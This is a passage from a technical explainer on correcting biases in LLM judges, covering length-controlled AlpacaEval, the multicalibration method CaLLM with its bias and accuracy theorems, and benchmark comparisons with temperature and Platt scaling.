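All these methods use only the judge's scores or probabilities. Two outputs that receive identical values therefore still have identical values after correction, even if one got its score because of its length.

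### Predicting the verdict at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore adds length to the correction. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises the method, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The developer then sets the length difference to zero and recomputes the prediction.

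Suppose the judge prefers the longer of two answers with a logit of 0.6, a probability of 65%, and the regression attributes +1.0 of the logit to length. At equal length the logit would be −0.4, or 40%, so the verdict would switch to the other answer. On AlpacaEval, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, measured on 38 models.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee better win rates. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) had GPT-4 answer the same questions in different styles and compared the judge's win rates with those from human annotators:

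| Style of answer | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved all three win rates further from the human ones. The regression uses only the judge's preferences, so it can't separate the judge's length bias from a preference about length that people share. Very short answers often leave out something useful, and setting the length difference to zero also removes the penalty for that omission.

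Length control also needs both short and long answers from every model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always long, the regression can't separate the model's quality from the length of its answers. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers as well.

### Correcting the judge within groups

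Human labels make it possible to remove only the part of a length preference that people don't share. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 55% chance of being better in 1,000 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Number | Judge's probability | People prefer the first | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer longer | 500 | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| First answer shorter | 500 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
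| All | 1,000 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Overall, the judge is perfectly calibrated, so neither temperature nor Platt scaling would change anything. But its confidence is 15 points too high in one group and 15 points too low in the other. Correcting each group reverses the 500 verdicts in the first row, which raises accuracy from 55% to 65%. In general, a verdict should be reversed when the judge is wrong on most similar comparisons.

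Multicalibration does this for many groups at once. A typical algorithm finds a group and a range of probabilities in which the average prediction differs from the average outcome, shifts the predictions there, and repeats. Every substantial shift reduces the squared error, so the process eventually ends.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, published in October 2026, applies this to LLM judges under the name CaLLM. It defines bias as before, as the largest gap between predicted and actual human preference in any confidence band within a group. Length groups depend on whether one answer is longer than the other, and model-family groups on which of the answers, if any, come from the judge's own family. Position needs an extra step, because every comparison has a first and a second answer. The paper orders each pair alphabetically by the names of the models that wrote the answers, then groups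 the pairs by whether the judge saw them in that order.

The correction works as follows:

1. The judge states its probability that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, an embedding. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. MCGrad, a multicalibration method built on decision trees, receives these numbers, the judge's probability and the human preferences for a calibration set. It learns a corrected probability.

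CaLLM doesn't need a list of the groups. The embeddings may contain enough information about length, style or origin for the trees to detect the errors.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 limits the bias that remains in a group. Write $f$ for the corrected probability, and $g(X) = 1$ if comparison $X$ belongs to the group. For each confidence band $I$, let $q_I$ be the share of all comparisons whose corrected probability falls in the band, and $r_I$ the share that fall in the band and also belong to the group. Let $h$ be any function of the corrector's inputs that stands in for the group. Then

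$$\text{bias}_g(f) \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_h + q_I\,(\lambda_I\varphi_I + \chi_I\psi_I)}{r_I}$$

- $\alpha\,\tau_h$ is the error that the multicalibration method tolerates, where $\tau_h$ reflects how noisy the outcomes are.
- $\lambda_I$ is the part of the judge's error that its inputs don't reveal, and $\varphi_I$ is the part of group membership that they don't reveal.
- $\psi_I$ is the error from using $h$ as a stand-in for the group, and $\chi_I$ is a limit on the systematic error still visible in the inputs.

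The last four terms appear as products, so either factor can make a product small. A corrector that can't identify which comparisons belong to a group can still remove the group's bias if it can identify where the judge goes wrong. The denominator weakens the guarantee for rare groups. With the same numerator, the limit for a group that makes up 1% of comparisons is ten times as high as for one that makes up 10%.

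The paper also proves that the product $\lambda_I \varphi_I$ can't be dropped from the bound. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while people prefer it in 70% of one half of the comparisons and 30% of the other half. The judge is calibrated overall but has a bias of 20 points in each half. If the corrector's inputs are the same for every comparison, it can't learn to tell the halves apart.

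Naming a group, which means giving the corrector $g(X)$ as an extra input, makes both $\varphi_I$ and $\psi_I$ zero. The limit becomes

$$\text{bias}_g(f) \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{r_I}$$

so only the tolerated error remains. Position, length and model family are easy to record, and there is little reason to leave them out.

Theorem 2 concerns accuracy. Let $f_0$ be the judge's original probability, $f^\star$ the corrected one, and $C$ the set of comparisons on which the verdict changes. Then

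$$\text{Acc}(f^\star) - \text{Acc}(f_0) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\,|2f^\star(X) - 1|\;\mathbf{1}[X \in C]\,\right] - 2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow} + \tau^{\downarrow})$$

where $\tau^{\uparrow}$ and $\tau^{\downarrow}$ are the noise terms for verdicts that change towards the first and the second answer. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, half the verdicts change and their new probability is 40%. The expectation is $0.5 \times |2 \times 0.4 - 1| = 0.1$, which matches the rise of ten points. With perfect multicalibration the last term is zero, and changing verdicts can't lower accuracy.

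The theorem requires calibration separately on comparisons where the original judge chose the first answer and on those where it chose the second. The theorem also describes the whole population. A corrector fitted to a few hundred labels may have a large $\alpha$, which can make the bound negative.

### Tests on five datasets

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* tested the method on five datasets of paired answers with human labels. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, was the main judge and also supplied the embeddings. Each test used four fifths of the data for fitting and the rest for measurement, and all comparisons for the same prompt were in the same part.

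The error measure sorts a group's comparisons by predicted probability and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of comparisons, so it needs no bins. A group's error is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total, and the error for each bias is that of its worst group. The median reductions in this error were about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Methods aimed at single biases, including order swapping, CalibraEval and length control, achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%.

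With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and bias, compared with 11 of 14 with the main judge. Replacing the main judge's embeddings with those of a small separate model worked nearly as well for position and family bias, but less well for length bias. Because the embeddings can come from a separate model, CaLLM can correct a commercial judge that returns only text.

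Naming the groups helped most with length, where the error fell from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answers to safety-related prompts, and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. Naming the model family could add little because the embeddings already identified it about 98% of the time.

CaLLM worked much better with more data. It cut the position error by more than three quarters on the two largest datasets, which have over 50,000 comparisons each, but only from 15.9% to 13.4% on MT-Bench, which has 709. A developer with a few hundred labels can expect results closer to those on MT-Bench, and may have only enough data to fit a single intercept or length term.

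### Comparison with temperature and Platt scaling

As mentioned earlier, CaLLM had a lower error than temperature and Platt scaling in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The same median reductions, worked out from the published results for the two simpler methods, show that this advantage is very uneven:

| Method | Position | Length | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 55% | 12% | 37% |
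| Platt scaling | 57% | 21% | 37% |
| CaLLM | 64% | 60% | 46% |

A temperature can't change which answer a judge prefers, yet the measured "position bias" fell by 55%. This is possible because the measure includes any gap between prediction and outcome in a group, and general overconfidence produces such a gap in every group. On the Chatbot Arena data, the uncorrected judge's error was 16.1% for position, for model family, and for a thousand groups formed without any particular bias in mind. Much of the position and family bias reported in the table was therefore probably overconfidence. For length, however, the correction within groups clearly did something that a global correction couldn't.

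A second version of the measure divides each error by the amount expected from chance. On this version, temperature and Platt scaling did better than CaLLM on RewardBench for both position and family. CaLLM's probabilities there are closer to 0% and 100%, so less error is expected from chance, and dividing by this smaller amount makes the same gap larger.

All three methods improved the log-loss, which is the average NLL per comparison. Platt scaling gave the same results as temperature scaling to two decimal places, so the table shows only one of them:

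| Dataset | Accuracy: raw | Temperature | CaLLM | Log-loss: raw | Temperature | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 63% | 64% | 69% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Chatbot Arena | 63% | 65% | 68% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| PPE | 64% | 65% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 86% | 88% | 93% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 79% | 80% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Accuracy rises under temperature scaling on all five datasets, which a positive temperature can't cause by itself. Rounding could explain a rise from 63% to 64%, but not from 63% to 65%. Ties are another possible cause, because the paper counts a probability of exactly 50% as a vote for the first answer, and judges that state their confidence often give round numbers. Temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged, but a tiny numerical error could push these ties below the cut-off and turn them into votes for the second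 answer. This would raise accuracy only if the second answer was better in most ties, which is possible if the judge leans towards the first. The paper doesn't explain the rise, and its cause remains unknown.

Until someone finds it, the temperature column is the safer baseline for judging CaLLM's accuracy. Against that baseline, the gains are one to five points instead of two to seven.

Some of these gains may not come from removing bias. CaLLM takes embeddings of both answers as input and is trained on tens of thousands of human preferences, so it could learn to predict those preferences partly without the judge. Training the same corrector without the judge's probability would show how much the judge contributes.

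### Limits of learning from human labels

Correction moves a judge towards the preferences of the people who labelled the data, including any unjustified preference for long or confident answers. The result also depends on which question the annotators were asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer, and the CaLLM tests used the helpfulness labels. A developer who wants a judge of safety would need the safety labels, and might get opposite corrections for some groups. Annotators also disagree with one another. In the study by Wang and colleagues, they matched the majority view only 72% of the time on average, even though their own votes counted towards it.

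Rare groups are difficult in practice as well as in the theorem, because a small group has few labels, which makes its error estimate noisy. The corrector also can't fix a bias that can't be detected from its inputs. For example, embeddings of the two answers don't show that the judge saw one model's name in the prompt.

CaLLM also finds correlations rather than causes. If a judge favours answers with headings, and long answers usually have headings, the corrector may learn to discount long answers. It would then wrongly mark down a new model that writes long answers without headings. The tests used different prompts for fitting and measurement, but they didn't set aside whole models. A judge's error rates can differ sharply between models, as the maths and biology comparisons in the previous section showed, so a developer should test the correction on answers from a model that wasn't used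 to fit it.

### Bias first, temperature last

A developer may want to correct a judge's verdicts and also have reliable confidence in them. The steps should go in this order:

1. Judge every pair in both orders and average the logits.
2. Fit a correction for the remaining biases on human labels, starting with an intercept or a length term and moving to multicalibration if there are enough labels.
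3. Fit a temperature on labels not used in step 2.
4. Check accuracy and calibration within each group on a third set of labels.

Averaging comes first because it needs no labels and removes position bias from each pair exactly, leaving less bias for the fitted correction to remove. Temperature scaling comes after the bias corrections because they change the logits it scales.

Suppose a judge doubles the correct logit and then adds 1 for whichever answer comes first. The correct logits are 1 and −1, equally often, so the better answer should have a probability of 73%. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, its logits are 3 and −1, and the temperature with the lowest NLL is 2.43. Averaging the logits over both orders removes the bias and gives 2 and −2, for which the correct temperature is 2. If the developer keeps 2.43, which partly compensated for the bias, the judge reports 69%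 instead of 73%.

The temperature fitted in step 3 can't undo the reversed verdicts. It will often change the probabilities little, because a regression that fits a multiplier already contains a temperature, and multicalibrated probabilities should already be calibrated overall. A fitted temperature well above 1 therefore suggests that the correction from step 2 overfitted its labels. The temperature will reduce the resulting overconfidence, but it applies equally to every group and can miscalibrate groups that were already calibrated, so the check within groups comes last.

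If the developer also wants to correct a pass rate, the TPR and TNR have to be measured again on the new verdicts.
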